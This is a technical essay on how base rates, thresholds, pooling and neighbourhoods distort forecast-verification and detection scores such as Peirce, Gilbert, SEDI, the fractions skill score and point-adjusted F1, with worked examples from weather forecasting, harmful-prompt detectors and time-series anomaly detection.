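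The same two best cases give the ceilings for the other scores. Heidke's ceiling is 2q(1 − s) / (s + q − 2sq) when q is below s, and 2s(1 − q) / (s + q − 2sq) when q is above s. Gilbert's ceiling is the smaller of the odds q / (1 − q) and s / (1 − s) divided by the larger. The following ceilings apply when the event is present in 1% of cases.

| Flag rate | Peirce ceiling | Heidke ceiling | Gilbert ceiling |
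|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The bottom row has 100,000 cases and 1,000 events. A detector with a very high threshold flags 100 cases, and every flag is right. Its Peirce score is 0.10 and its Heidke score is 0.18. Another detector flags 1,000 cases and half of its flags are wrong, yet it scores 0.49 on both. The first detector's low scores are correct, because it misses 900 of the 1,000 events. But someone who sees only a Peirce score of 0.10 can't tell whether the detector is poor at recognising the event or is very good at it and has its threshold too high.

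As the threshold rises from its minimum, the ceiling climbs to 1, where the number of flags equals the number of events, and then falls towards 0. Flagging ten times as many cases as there are events lowers the Peirce ceiling by 9 points, while flagging a tenth as many lowers it by 90. The Heidke ceiling falls by about the same amount in both cases. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, and the highest possible score with that many warnings was 0.98 for Peirce and 0.67 for Heidke.

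The example detector from the opening section, with a base rate of 10%, shows how the ceiling and the score move together.

| Threshold τ | Flag rate | Peirce (ceiling) | Heidke (ceiling) | Score / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.70 (0.81) | 0.40 (0.46) | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.40 (0.60) | 0.49 (0.73) | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.17) | 0.44 |

The last column is the same for Peirce and Heidke because each score is the excess of hits over chance multiplied by something that depends only on q and s. Dividing a score by its ceiling produces a different metric, rather than simply removing the influence of the flag rate. When the flag rate is below the base rate, the quotient equals (precision − s) / (1 − s), which is precision corrected for chance. When the flag rate is above the base rate, it equals (H − q) / (1 − q), the hit rate corrected for chance. A detector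 that flags one case in 100,000 and gets it right would score the maximum of 1. The quotient is useful for judging how well a detector chose which cases to flag, given how many it flagged, but anyone who uses it to choose a threshold may end up with almost no flags.

The meteorologist H. H. Clayton proposed another chance-corrected score in 1927, and its ceiling falls when flags outnumber events. It subtracts the share of events among the unflagged cases from the precision, which for Finley gives 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.27. At a flag rate of 0.001 and a base rate of 0.01, a detector whose flags were all correct could reach 0.99 on Clayton's score, against 0.10 on Peirce's. If it flagged ten times as many cases as there were events, it could reach only 0.10 on Clayton's. A high threshold therefore limits the Heidke, Gilbert and Peirce scores because of how they define success. The correction for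 chance doesn't cause that limit, and it doesn't remove it either.

Chance correction also does not cancel the other effects of changing how often a forecast calls the event. *A Free Knob* (2026) compares a forecasting model with a cascade built on top of it, and finds that a transform that changes only the forecasts' calibration erases much of the cascade's lead on the critical success index. When the same counts were rescored with the equitable threat score, which corrects for chance, the transform still erased between 41% and 88% of the lead at the five thresholds where the cascade was ahead. Each share was within 5 percentage points of the share erased under the uncorrected index. The paper's explanation is that the correction subtracts the hits a random forecast would get at the same frequency, and a forecast with real skill can gain more from a change in frequency than the correction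 removes.

### What makes a score equitable

By 1992 meteorologists had many skill scores but no agreed reason for preferring one. Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy proposed a test: constant forecasts and forecasts chosen at random "should be accorded the same level of skill" (quoted in Taggart and Loveday, 2026, *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*). A score that meets this condition is equitable. It gives the same expected score, usually 0, to always warning, never warning and tossing a coin.

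Accuracy fails, since never warning of tornadoes gets 98.2% and always warning gets 1.8%. F1 and the critical success index fail because flagging everything beats flagging at random. Peirce passes, and it becomes clear why when one writes it as a set of points for each forecast:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | (1 − s) / s | −1 |
| Don't warn | −1 | s / (1 − s) |

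The average of these points over all cases is H − F. With Finley's base rate, a hit earns 54 points, a correct negative earns about 0.02, and either kind of error loses 1. Someone who always warns earns 54 points on 1.8% of occasions and loses 1 on the rest, which averages zero. Someone who never warns loses 1 on 1.8% of occasions and earns 0.02 on the rest, which also averages zero, as does any random mixture of the two.

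In Peirce's score, the points for each outcome depend only on the base rate. Gandin and Murphy made this a second requirement and concluded that, for two categories, only Peirce's score and scores equivalent to it satisfy their conditions. Heidke's score gives a random flagger an expected score of 0, but it fails the second requirement because the points it gives for a hit depend on how often the detector flags.

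Hogan and colleagues (2010) found in *Equitability revisited* that the equitable threat score fails both requirements for equitability. The cause is the denominator of Gilbert's formula. Subtracting the average number of random hits would centre the score on 0 if the score rose linearly with the number of hits. But each extra hit also means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so the denominator shrinks as the numerator grows. A chance gain in hits therefore raises the score more than an equal chance loss lowers it, and the average is above 0.

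On a very small test, random flagging can have a positive average Gilbert score. If one of ten cases is an event and a random flagger flags one case, the expected number of hits is 0.1. The flag lands on the event one time in ten, giving a Gilbert score of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The other nine times, the score is −0.1 / 1.9 = −0.053. The average is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.053 = 0.053, which is higher than the score of 0 for never flagging. On the same test, a miss gives −0.111 on both Heidke and Peirce, and both scores average exactly 0.

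Hogan and colleagues report that the expected equitable threat score of a random forecasting system is always positive, and drops below 0.01 only with more than about 30 samples. They call such measures "asymptotically equitable", meaning that they are equitable only as the sample becomes infinitely large. The error is negligible for a national weather service with thousands of forecasts. It could matter in a short trial, or when scores are averaged over many small groups of cases, because the positive biases don't cancel. Hogan and colleagues found that two other asymptotically equitable measures, the odds ratio skill score and the symmetric extreme dependency score, depart further from equitability than the equitable threat score, particularly when events are rare.

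### The threshold that maximises Peirce

An equitable score treats all uninformed forecasts alike. It still has to tell informed forecasters something about when to warn, and the table of points for Peirce shows what. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event will happen with probability p. The expected points from warning are p(1 − s)/s − (1 − p), and from not warning they are (1 − p)s/(1 − s) − p. Subtracting the second from the first gives

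gain from warning = p/s − (1 − p)/(1 − s)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than s. Warning whenever the event is more likely than usual, even if it is still unlikely, therefore maximizes the Peirce score. This threshold gives the point on the ROC curve farthest above the diagonal.

In the example detector, 23% of the cases scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 are events. That is above the base rate of 10%, so lowering the threshold to include these cases raises the Peirce score from 0.40 to 0.70, although the detector then flags 270 cases for 100 events. The Heidke and Gilbert scores fall, because their break-even probability is s + (1 − 2s) × Heidke / 2, which is 29% for this detector at τ = 0.7 and so above 23%. The break-even probability for the critical success index also depends on the forecaster's performance. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*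 (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) cites the rule that a forecaster should warn when the probability exceeds hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). Under this rule, less skilful forecasters should warn at lower probabilities than skilful ones, and the probability required for a warning never exceeds 50%.

None of these rules accounts for how the warning will be used. A user for whom a miss does R times as much harm as a false alarm should act when the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + R). Peirce's rule gives the same threshold only if R equals (1 − s)/s, which is 9 at a base rate of 10%, 54 for Finley's tornadoes and 99 at a base rate of 1%. These values follow from the base rate, not from the harm a missed event does, so if a city became twice as prone to floods, Peirce's rule would count each missed flood as about half as serious relative to a false alarm.

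Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology worry that the score could lead to false alarms that erode public trust in the service. If an event has a base rate below 1%, forecasters can improve their expected score by warning whenever its chance exceeds 1%. Taggart and colleagues add that forecasters don't know the final base rate in advance and have to keep estimating it. One published rule for forecasters with no prior knowledge of the climate estimates it as the number of events so far plus one, divided by the number of forecasts plus two. A forecaster who follows this rule may set the warning threshold at a 5% risk early in the season and 2% later, although the danger to the public has not changed.

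### Forecasts that move with the climate

The 2026 paper by Taggart and Loveday extends this objection from single warnings to a broad class of equitable scores for categories and amounts. Their main practical target is the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), which Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues introduced in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (2010). Weather centres widely use SEEPS to check rainfall forecasts from physics-based and machine-learning models. It sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy, and sets the boundary between light and heavy so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain in the local climate.

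Taggart and Loveday consider a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of dry weather, 50% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. Where only 30% of days are dry, the forecast that optimises the expected SEEPS score is "dry". If half the days are dry, the best forecast is "light". If 80% are dry, it is "heavy", even though the forecaster thinks heavy rain is the least likely category. Heavy rain falls there on only about 7% of days, so a 10% chance is above average, while the 40% chance of dry weather is well below the usual 80%. The score rewards a forecast that differs from the climate average in the direction the evidence supports.

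They also follow one imaginary rain system across nine places with different climates. The forecaster holds the same beliefs everywhere, with a 65% chance of some rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a mean of 2.9 mm. If the forecaster has to name a single amount, the best answer under one of the equitable scores in their class falls from 11.6 mm at the driest place to 0 mm at the wettest. The forecaster thinks there is less than a 2.5% chance of 11.6 mm or more. A forecaster who reported the mean or the median would name the same amount in all nine places.

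Both results come from comparing two curves. One gives the forecaster's probability that rainfall will be at or below each amount, and the other gives the share of days in the local climate with rainfall at or below that amount. The best forecast lies where the forecaster's curve crosses from below the climate's curve to above it. With only two categories, this rule becomes "warn if p is greater than s", so the Peirce score's behaviour is the simplest case of a general pattern. The pattern does not cover every equitable score. Taggart and Loveday give the example of LEPSCAT, a three-category score that is equitable but has a different best strategy.

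Reporting a probability instead of a yes or no only partly solves the problem. Taggart and Loveday construct an equitable score for probabilities under which honest reporting is an optimal strategy. Earlier work had shown this to be impossible for scores that vary smoothly with the stated probability. In the two-category version, the penalty is s for stating a probability above the base rate s when the event does not happen, and 1 − s for stating one at or below it when the event happens. The score therefore depends only on whether the forecast is above the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, forecasts of 2% and 99% always get the same score.

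### Why forecasters wanted equitable scores

Gandin and Murphy wanted to prevent forecasters from scoring well by favouring one category, as other scores allowed. In long-range forecasts of monthly rainfall, a seemingly sensible scoring table encouraged forecasters to predict "near normal" more often than near-normal months occurred. Finley's case is an extreme version, since accuracy rewards a forecaster for never predicting a tornado, whereas an equitable score gives no credit for that.

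Equitability also seems to help with comparisons. It is easier to get hits by luck in a wet climate than in a dry one, and *Forecast verification* says that the correction in the equitable threat score makes comparisons across regions fairer. Ebert and Milne (2022) defend Peirce's score for rare and severe events, arguing that it is the only score in the literature that meets their three conditions for measuring skill in such forecasts. Several authors have also recommended equitability as a neutral default when nobody has told the forecaster how to turn probabilities into warnings.

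Rodwell and colleagues gave two further reasons, which Taggart and Loveday examine. One is that equitable scores discourage bias and push the distribution of forecasts towards the distribution of outcomes. Taggart and Loveday test this with a simulated quantity that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. By their formulas, when the forecaster has only weak evidence, forecasts of the mean have a standard deviation of 1.3, and forecasts that optimise the equitable scores have one of 12.7. With strong evidence, the figures are 2.7 and 4.9. In both cases, the forecasts of the mean are closer to the quantity's real distribution.

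The other reason is resistance to hedging, which here means relabelling some forecasts afterwards to improve the score. Taggart and Loveday accept that moving forecasts from one SEEPS category to the next can improve the average score only if the original category occurred less often after those forecasts than it does in general. But they point out that this result concerns changes made once the outcomes are known. A forecaster who knows the scoring rule beforehand will still shift forecasts towards whatever it rewards.

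Taggart and Loveday also dispute the common description of equitability as giving all "unskilful" forecasts the same score. Constant forecasts have no discrimination, meaning they can't separate events from non-events, but some are better than others. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" is far better calibrated than one who always says "tornado". Taggart and Loveday suggest that the best constant forecast for the purpose at hand may be a more meaningful zero point, which is the same idea as the Dutch Draw baseline restricted to constant forecasts.

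This seems to settle most of the dispute. Equitability is a sensible requirement for testing whether a detector's flags carry any information, because every uninformed strategy should then get the same score. It is a poor basis for choosing the threshold, which should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, because an equitable score weights the errors by the base rate instead. Ebert and Milne's case for Peirce is strongest where a miss is many times worse than a false alarm, as it often is with severe events, though the right multiple may differ from the one the base rate implies.

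Taggart and colleagues propose fixing the penalties in advance instead. In the two-category version of their score, the penalty is α for a miss and 1 − α for a false alarm. The designers of the service choose α between 0 and 1, and it is best to warn when the probability exceeds 1 − α. With α = 0.7, the threshold is 30% in every climate. Finley's total penalty would then be 0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 72 = 37.7, slightly more than the 35.7 for never warning. With α = 0.8, Finley's penalty falls to 32.8 and the penalty for never warning rises to 40.8.

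## Changing what counts as an event

A rainfall warning involves two thresholds. The flagging threshold τ applies to the predicted amount of rain, and the event threshold applies to the measured amount. Raising τ removes warnings but leaves the weather record, and therefore the base rate, unchanged. Raising the event threshold reclassifies some days as non-events, which lowers the base rate without changing the warnings. An AI safety evaluator who counts only harms above some severity is also setting an event threshold.

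### Moving each threshold in turn

The table below sorts 1,000 imaginary days at one weather station by the rain that a model predicted and the rain that fell.

| | Up to 10 mm fell | 10–20 mm fell | Over 20 mm fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 mm predicted | 855 | 40 | 5 | 900 |
| 10–20 mm predicted | 42 | 31 | 7 | 80 |
| Over 20 mm predicted | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 900 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |

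With each threshold at either 10 or 20 mm, there are four ways to score the same predictions. Chance levels are in brackets.

| Event | Warning | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 10 mm | over 10 mm | 55 | 45 | 45 | 0.910 (0.820) | 0.38 (0.05) |
| over 10 mm | over 20 mm | 17 | 3 | 83 | 0.914 (0.884) | 0.17 (0.02) |
| over 20 mm | over 10 mm | 15 | 85 | 5 | 0.910 (0.884) | 0.14 (0.02) |
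| over 20 mm | over 20 mm | 8 | 12 | 12 | 0.976 (0.961) | 0.25 (0.01) |

From the first row to the second, only τ rises, which removes 80 warnings. This turns 38 hits into misses and 42 false alarms into correct negatives. Accuracy therefore rises slightly, while the critical success index falls by more than half.

Raising the event threshold from the first row to the third, with the forecaster's warnings unchanged, turns 80 event days into non-events. The forecaster had warned on 40 of them, and those hits become false alarms. The other 40 were misses and become correct negatives, so accuracy stays the same. The hit rate rises from 55% to 75% because the model is better at detecting the heaviest days, while precision falls from 55% to 15%. Raising τ, by contrast, can never raise the hit rate.

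The two middle rows have identical chance levels because the formulas for chance accuracy and the chance critical success index are symmetric in the base rate and the flag rate, so lowering either rate from 10% to 2% has the same effect. The critical success index is low in both rows mainly because the numbers of warnings and events no longer match. With 100 of one and 20 of the other, the index can't exceed 20/100.

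Forecasters often move both thresholds together, since they check heavy-rain warnings against heavy rain. Accuracy rises from 0.910 in the first row to 0.976 in the last, but chance accuracy rises faster, so the lead over chance shrinks from 9 points to 1.5.

### When events become very rare

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, examined this joint movement in 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They compared the UK Met Office's model with random forecasts and with persistence forecasts, which predict the same rainfall as in the previous six hours. At each event threshold, they set τ so that warnings were exactly as frequent as events. The resulting points (F, H) resemble a ROC curve but are not one, because a ROC curve keeps the event threshold fixed.

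As the event threshold rose, the hit rate fell towards zero. Stephenson and colleagues model the fall as a power of the base rate:

H ≈ κ × s^δ

Here κ is a constant and the exponent δ sets how fast the hit rate falls as events become rarer, with a smaller δ meaning a slower fall. A random flagger with a flag rate of s has a hit rate of s, so its δ is 1. The estimates of δ at Eskdalemuir were 0.21 for the Met Office model and 0.48 for persistence. A hit rate could in theory stay constant as events become rarer, but according to Stephenson and colleagues, nobody had documented this for a real weather forecasting system.

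The next table shows what these two exponents imply if κ is 1 and warnings are as frequent as events. The odds ratio is H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H)), the odds of a warning when the event happens divided by the odds of one when it doesn't. Each cell gives the better forecast first.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Peirce | Gilbert | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.923 / 0.866 | 0.57 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.15 | 36 / 6 |
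| 0.01 | 0.988 / 0.982 | 0.37 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.05 | 97 / 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.9985 / 0.9981 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.02 | 399 / 39 |

Accuracy approaches 1 for both forecasts and for random ones. The Peirce, Gilbert and Heidke scores and the critical success index approach 0, while the odds ratio grows without limit. A reader who looks only at the Gilbert score might conclude that nobody can forecast extreme rain with skill, while one who looks only at the odds ratio might conclude that extreme rain is the easiest kind to forecast.

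Göber and colleagues encountered this contradiction in 2004. They trusted the rising odds ratio and suggested that heavy rain has clearer precursors. Stephenson and colleagues show that both trends appear whenever δ is between 0 and 1, so a rising odds ratio alone is not evidence for that explanation.

The falling scores are still useful. A Peirce score of 0.23 at a base rate of 0.001 means the forecasts miss about three quarters of the events, which matters to anyone relying on the warnings. At any given base rate, the scores also rank the better forecast first. But they are a poor guide to whether a forecaster handles extreme rain better or worse than their record on moderate rain would suggest.

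### The symmetric extremal dependence index

To measure how fast the hits disappear, Stephenson and colleagues proposed the extreme dependency score, 2 ln s / ln(sH) − 1. It ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always warns gets a perfect 1. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, proposed two replacements that use both H and F. One is the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI):

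SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

The numerator is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. The index is 0 when H equals F, as it does on average for random flags, and approaches 1 as the forecasts become perfect. When warnings are as frequent as events, the index approaches (1 − δ) / (1 + δ) as events become very rare, so different forecasts can have different limits. For the two forecasts in the table above, SEDI falls from 0.77 to 0.70 to 0.67 for one and from 0.43 to 0.37 to 0.36 for the other.

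Ferro and Stephenson call a measure base-rate independent if H and F alone determine it. The first row of the rainfall example has the same counts as one of their tables, with H = 0.55, F = 0.05 and a SEDI of 0.71. When they raise the base rate from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing H or F, SEDI stays at 0.71, while the older score falls from 0.59 to 0.34. SEDI can still change when the event threshold changes, because redefining the event changes which days the forecaster has to pick out, and usually changes H and F as well.

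SEDI also depends on τ. In the four rows of the rainfall example it is 0.71, 0.54, 0.82 and 0.68, although the predictions are the same. Ferro and Stephenson therefore require recalibrating first, by choosing τ so that warnings are as frequent as events, as in the first and last rows. They suggest reporting the bias of the original forecasts separately. Recalibration suits a comparison of two models, but it is awkward for a public warning service. Tornado warnings, for example, outnumber tornadoes, so a recalibrated score would describe a different set of warnings from the one the service issued.

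SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero. A zero is most likely when events are rare, and good forecasts can produce one. Without the three false alarms in the second row, for example, F would be 0 and SEDI undefined. The limit also does not depend on κ. Hit rates of 0.8 × s^0.2 and 0.4 × s^0.2 both lead to a limit of 0.67, although the first forecaster always catches twice as many events as the second.

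The other replacement, the extremal dependence index (EDI), keeps only the first two terms in the numerator and denominator of the SEDI formula. Resistance to gaming is only partly proven. Ferro and Stephenson prove that withdrawing warnings at random raises EDI only if the forecasts were worse than chance, but for SEDI they have only numerical experiments. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, a conference abstract from Croatia's weather service, report that EDI assessed wind forecasts consistently for both frequent and rare events, though some known limitations of such measures remained.

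### False skill from pooled data

The base rate can also vary within a single evaluation when the cases come from different places. Suppose two sites have 1,000 cases each, and the event is present in 10% of cases at the first site and 50% at the second. A random flagger at each site flags cases at that site's base rate. The expected counts are as follows.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce | Gilbert |
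|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| Site 2 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 260 | 340 | 340 | 1,060 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The pooled table shows apparent skill even though neither flagger has any. The pooled hit rate is 260/600, or 0.43, and the pooled false-alarm rate is 340/1,400, or 0.24. This difference arises because most flags and most events are at the second site. The chance correction is based on a random flagger that spreads 600 flags evenly over all 2,000 cases and would hit 180 events, so the other 80 hits are counted as skill.

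If each site's flag rate equals its base rate and the sites have equal numbers of cases, the pooled Peirce score is the variance of the base rates divided by s(1 − s), where s is the pooled base rate. Here that is 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19. The false skill disappears if the flagger uses the same rate at both sites. Using a score that is independent of the base rate does not prevent false skill, since Peirce and SEDI both have that property and the pooled SEDI is 0.28.

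Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, investigated this effect after forecasts had scored as more skillful on common metrics than experience suggested. Their first example has two islands where forecasting is impossible. Each island's temperatures are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is α on one island and −α on the other. The forecasts are independent draws from the same distributions, and the event is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α. The pooled scores were zero at α = 0 and rose as α increased, both for yes-or-no forecasts (the Gilbert score) and for probabilities (the Brier skill score and a score derived from the area under the ROC curve). By the variance formula, an α of 1 gives a Gilbert score of about 0.30.

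The second example shows that pooling can also weight the sites unevenly. The event is now a temperature above 2. The forecasts for the first island have no skill, and those for the second have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. When both climates have a standard deviation of 1, the event is rare on both islands. The Gilbert scores are about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score of 0.19 is near their average. Hamill and Juras then raise the second island's standard deviation to 3, which makes the event about eleven times as common there as on the first. The second island's score rises to 0.53. The pooled score rises to 0.50, well above the two islands' average of 0.27, because more than 98% of all hits now come from the second island.

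The third example uses real data, 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States. Adding the counts from all grid points into one table gave a Gilbert score of about 0.415. The score fell to about 0.28 when the grid points were sorted into six groups by how often such rain falls, each group was scored separately, and the scores were averaged with weights for group size. The forecasts had real skill, but pooling the counts inflated the score by almost half.

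Whether the extra skill counts as false depends on what the user already knows. The pooled flags would inform someone who doesn't know which site a case comes from, but not the residents of either site, who are normally the people a forecast is for. Inflation also makes systems harder to compare, because giving forecasts a lot of credit for knowing the climate pushes good and mediocre ones towards the same high score.

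Hamill and Juras recommend scoring groups with similar base rates separately and, if one number is necessary, averaging the scores weighted by group size. Scores for small groups are noisy. Alternatively, the evaluator can define the event relative to each place, for example as rain above the local 90th percentile, so that the base rate is 10% everywhere. This changes what the score measures, because the same warning then refers to different amounts of rain in different places. Hamill and Juras also advise checking first that forecasts drawn from the local climate score zero under the chosen method.

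### When the sites are datasets

Developers of harmful-content detectors often test on a mix of datasets, some containing mostly attacks and others mostly ordinary requests. A detector that identifies which dataset a text comes from can score higher in the same way as the random flaggers at the two sites.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The detectors were simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations as it processed each prompt. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A detector could score perfectly on those eleven just by recognising the dataset, as it could at sites with base rates of 1 and 0. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

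For Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested the detector on each dataset in turn after training it on the others. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

Pooling does not explain all of this drop. A detector may also do worse on a new dataset because the attacks in it are unfamiliar. Among the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell most, by 25 points, on one that was half malicious and half benign, where knowing which dataset an example came from gives no clue to its label. Fomin's comparison therefore shows that the usual test overstates performance on new sources, but it does not separate the two causes.

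Scoring each dataset separately is harder here than for rainfall, because computing an area under the ROC curve requires both malicious and benign prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate*, a 2026 preprint, compares each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of benign ones. The areas for detectors on a Llama model ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 across nine held-out datasets, a spread that a single pooled figure would not show.

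### Scoring neighbourhoods instead of points

On a map, small errors of position create another problem. If a model predicts a storm one grid square too far east, a square-by-square comparison counts both a miss and a false alarm, and the forecast scores no better than one that puts the storm in the wrong country. The fractions skill score (FSS) gives credit for near misses. It first applies the event threshold to both maps, so that each square is either wet or dry. Then, for every square, it compares the share of wet squares in the surrounding window on the forecast map, f, with the share on the observed map, x:

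FSS = 1 − Σ(f − x)² / Σ(f² + x²)

The sums run over all squares. A window that extends n squares in each direction is 2n + 1 squares wide. For a narrow band of rain that the forecast misplaces by d squares, the score is 1 − d / (2n + 1) if the window is at least d squares wide. A band misplaced by one square therefore scores 0 without a neighbourhood and 0.67 with a window three squares wide.

Although the FSS is called a skill score, its denominator contains the forecast itself rather than an independent reference, so a score of 0 doesn't mark chance performance. Users usually call a forecast "useful" at window sizes where its FSS exceeds (1 + s) / 2, where s is the observed share of wet squares. If s is 0.1, the threshold is 0.55.

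*How to Derive Skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2025) shows that this cut-off, (1 + s) / 2, comes from an inconsistent calculation. It is supposed to be the score of a forecast that gives the base rate s at every square, but only the numerator uses that forecast. The denominator uses one in which random squares are fully wet. Using the same mix of forecasts in an algebraically equivalent form of the FSS gives s, and using the uniform forecast throughout gives 2s / (1 + s). At a base rate of 0.1, the three formulas give 0.55, 0.10 and 0.18.

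To find the true chance level, Antonio and Aitchison rewrite the score in terms of the average wet shares, f̄ and x̄, their variances, σf² and σx², and the correlation r between the two maps of shares:

FSS = (2f̄x̄ + 2σfσx r) / (f̄² + x̄² + σf² + σx²)

Their random forecast makes each square wet with probability s, independently of all the others. Both averages are then s and the correlation is 0. Averaging over (2n + 1)² independent squares reduces the variance of the forecast shares to s(1 − s) / (2n + 1)². Substituting these values gives

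random FSS = 2s² / (2s² + s(1 − s) / (2n + 1)² + σx²)

Without a neighbourhood, this random score equals s. It rises towards 1 as wider windows smooth both maps, so a fixed cut-off can't represent chance at every window size. Real rain is clustered, which keeps σx² high and slows the rise. For example, with s = 0.1 and a window five squares wide, the random score is 0.74 if the observed wet squares are scattered independently, but 0.27 if clustering keeps σx² at 0.05.

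Antonio and Aitchison tested the formula on six-hour rainfall forecasts for equatorial East Africa, defining the event as the wettest 10% of squares on each map. Simulated random forecasts closely matched the formula. On 15 March 2019, the real forecast passed the usual cut-off only with windows about 2,500 km wide, where the predicted and observed shares were negatively correlated. It beat the random forecast only with windows narrower than about 200 km. On 1 March, the forecast beat chance at every width, but it would have failed the usual cut-off with windows narrower than about 100 km. The cut-off can therefore be too lenient or too strict, but Antonio and Aitchison chose these days as striking examples and don't show how often either error occurs.

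One weakness of the random reference is that its scattered wet squares average out quickly, which lowers σf² and raises its score. A forecast with realistic clusters of rain has a higher σf² and can score below the random one even when its correlation with the observations is positive. On 31 May the forecast did not beat chance at any width, partly because its rain was more concentrated than the observed rain. A low FSS relative to chance should be read alongside the correlation, which shows whether the forecast had any information about where the rain would fall. Antonio and Aitchison also suggest comparing forecasts directly with climatology or persistence, and they leave open whether the old cut-off is useful for estimating how far a forecast has misplaced the rain.

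## Metrics on which random flagging can score high

The chance level of the fractions skill score rises as the window widens. On some detection metrics, the chance level can rise with the flagging threshold instead. Flagging everything or nothing scores close to zero on these metrics, but flagging at random at a rate in between can score 0.8 or more. An evaluator who tries only the two constant strategies would not notice this. Equitability rules out such high random scores because it requires random forecasts to score the same as constant ones.

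### One flag for a whole stretch

Time-series anomaly detectors look for faults in data such as server loads or spacecraft telemetry. They score every point in time, and the anomalous points usually come in unbroken stretches. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced an evaluation rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags at least one point in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator counts every point in that stretch as flagged, then calculates F1 point by point. The rule does not change flags outside the stretches.

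The reason for the rule, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, is that an operator who gets one alert during a fault can examine the data and find the rest of the fault. But the rule can change the score a lot. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), adjustment raises a detector's hit rate from 0.20 to 0.79 and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing its false alarms.

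Suppose a random flagger flags each point independently with probability q. It misses a stretch of L points only if it flags none of them, which happens with probability (1 − q)^L. Its adjusted hit rate is therefore

H = 1 − (1 − q)^L

while its false-alarm rate is still q. With a base rate of s, its adjusted F1 in a long series is 2sH / (s + sH + (1 − s)q). The table uses stretches of 500 points and a base rate of 5%.

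| Flag rate q | Adjusted hit rate | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 | Plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.002 |

Cutting the flag rate from 0.5 to 0.01 removes 98% of the false alarms. It hardly affects the hit rate, because a stretch of 500 points still gets five flags on average and needs only one to count as detected. Chance F1 peaks at about 0.92 when the flag rate is 0.007, and falls at lower rates because random flagging starts to miss whole stretches. Chance F1 is this high only when the stretches are long. At a flag rate of 0.01, it is 0.70 for stretches of 100 points and 0.15 for stretches of ten.

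*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) shows that on data with 5% anomalous points, the adjusted F1 of random scores climbs close to 1 as the threshold rises. On the paper's benchmark datasets, random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.80 to 0.97 at the best threshold, which was competitive with the best published detectors. Without adjustment, their F1 was 0.08 to 0.23.

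Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, repeated the test on the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomalous stretch each. The median adjusted F1 was 0.65 for random scores and 1.00 for the best of six real detectors. With plain F1, the medians were 0.02 and 0.61. For the archive's median stretch length (101 points) and median base rate (0.34%), the formula above gives random scores an adjusted F1 of at most 0.29. Lyu chose the best of 15 thresholds separately for each series, which probably explains part of the difference between 0.29 and 0.65.

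### Repairs to point adjustment

Counting a stretch as caught after one flag is reasonable if one alert is enough, but the adjusted precision also counts hundreds of correct flags that the detector never made. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of stretches caught with the unadjusted precision. A random flagger's precision is then 5% at every threshold, and its composite score cannot exceed 0.095, the score it would get by flagging everything.

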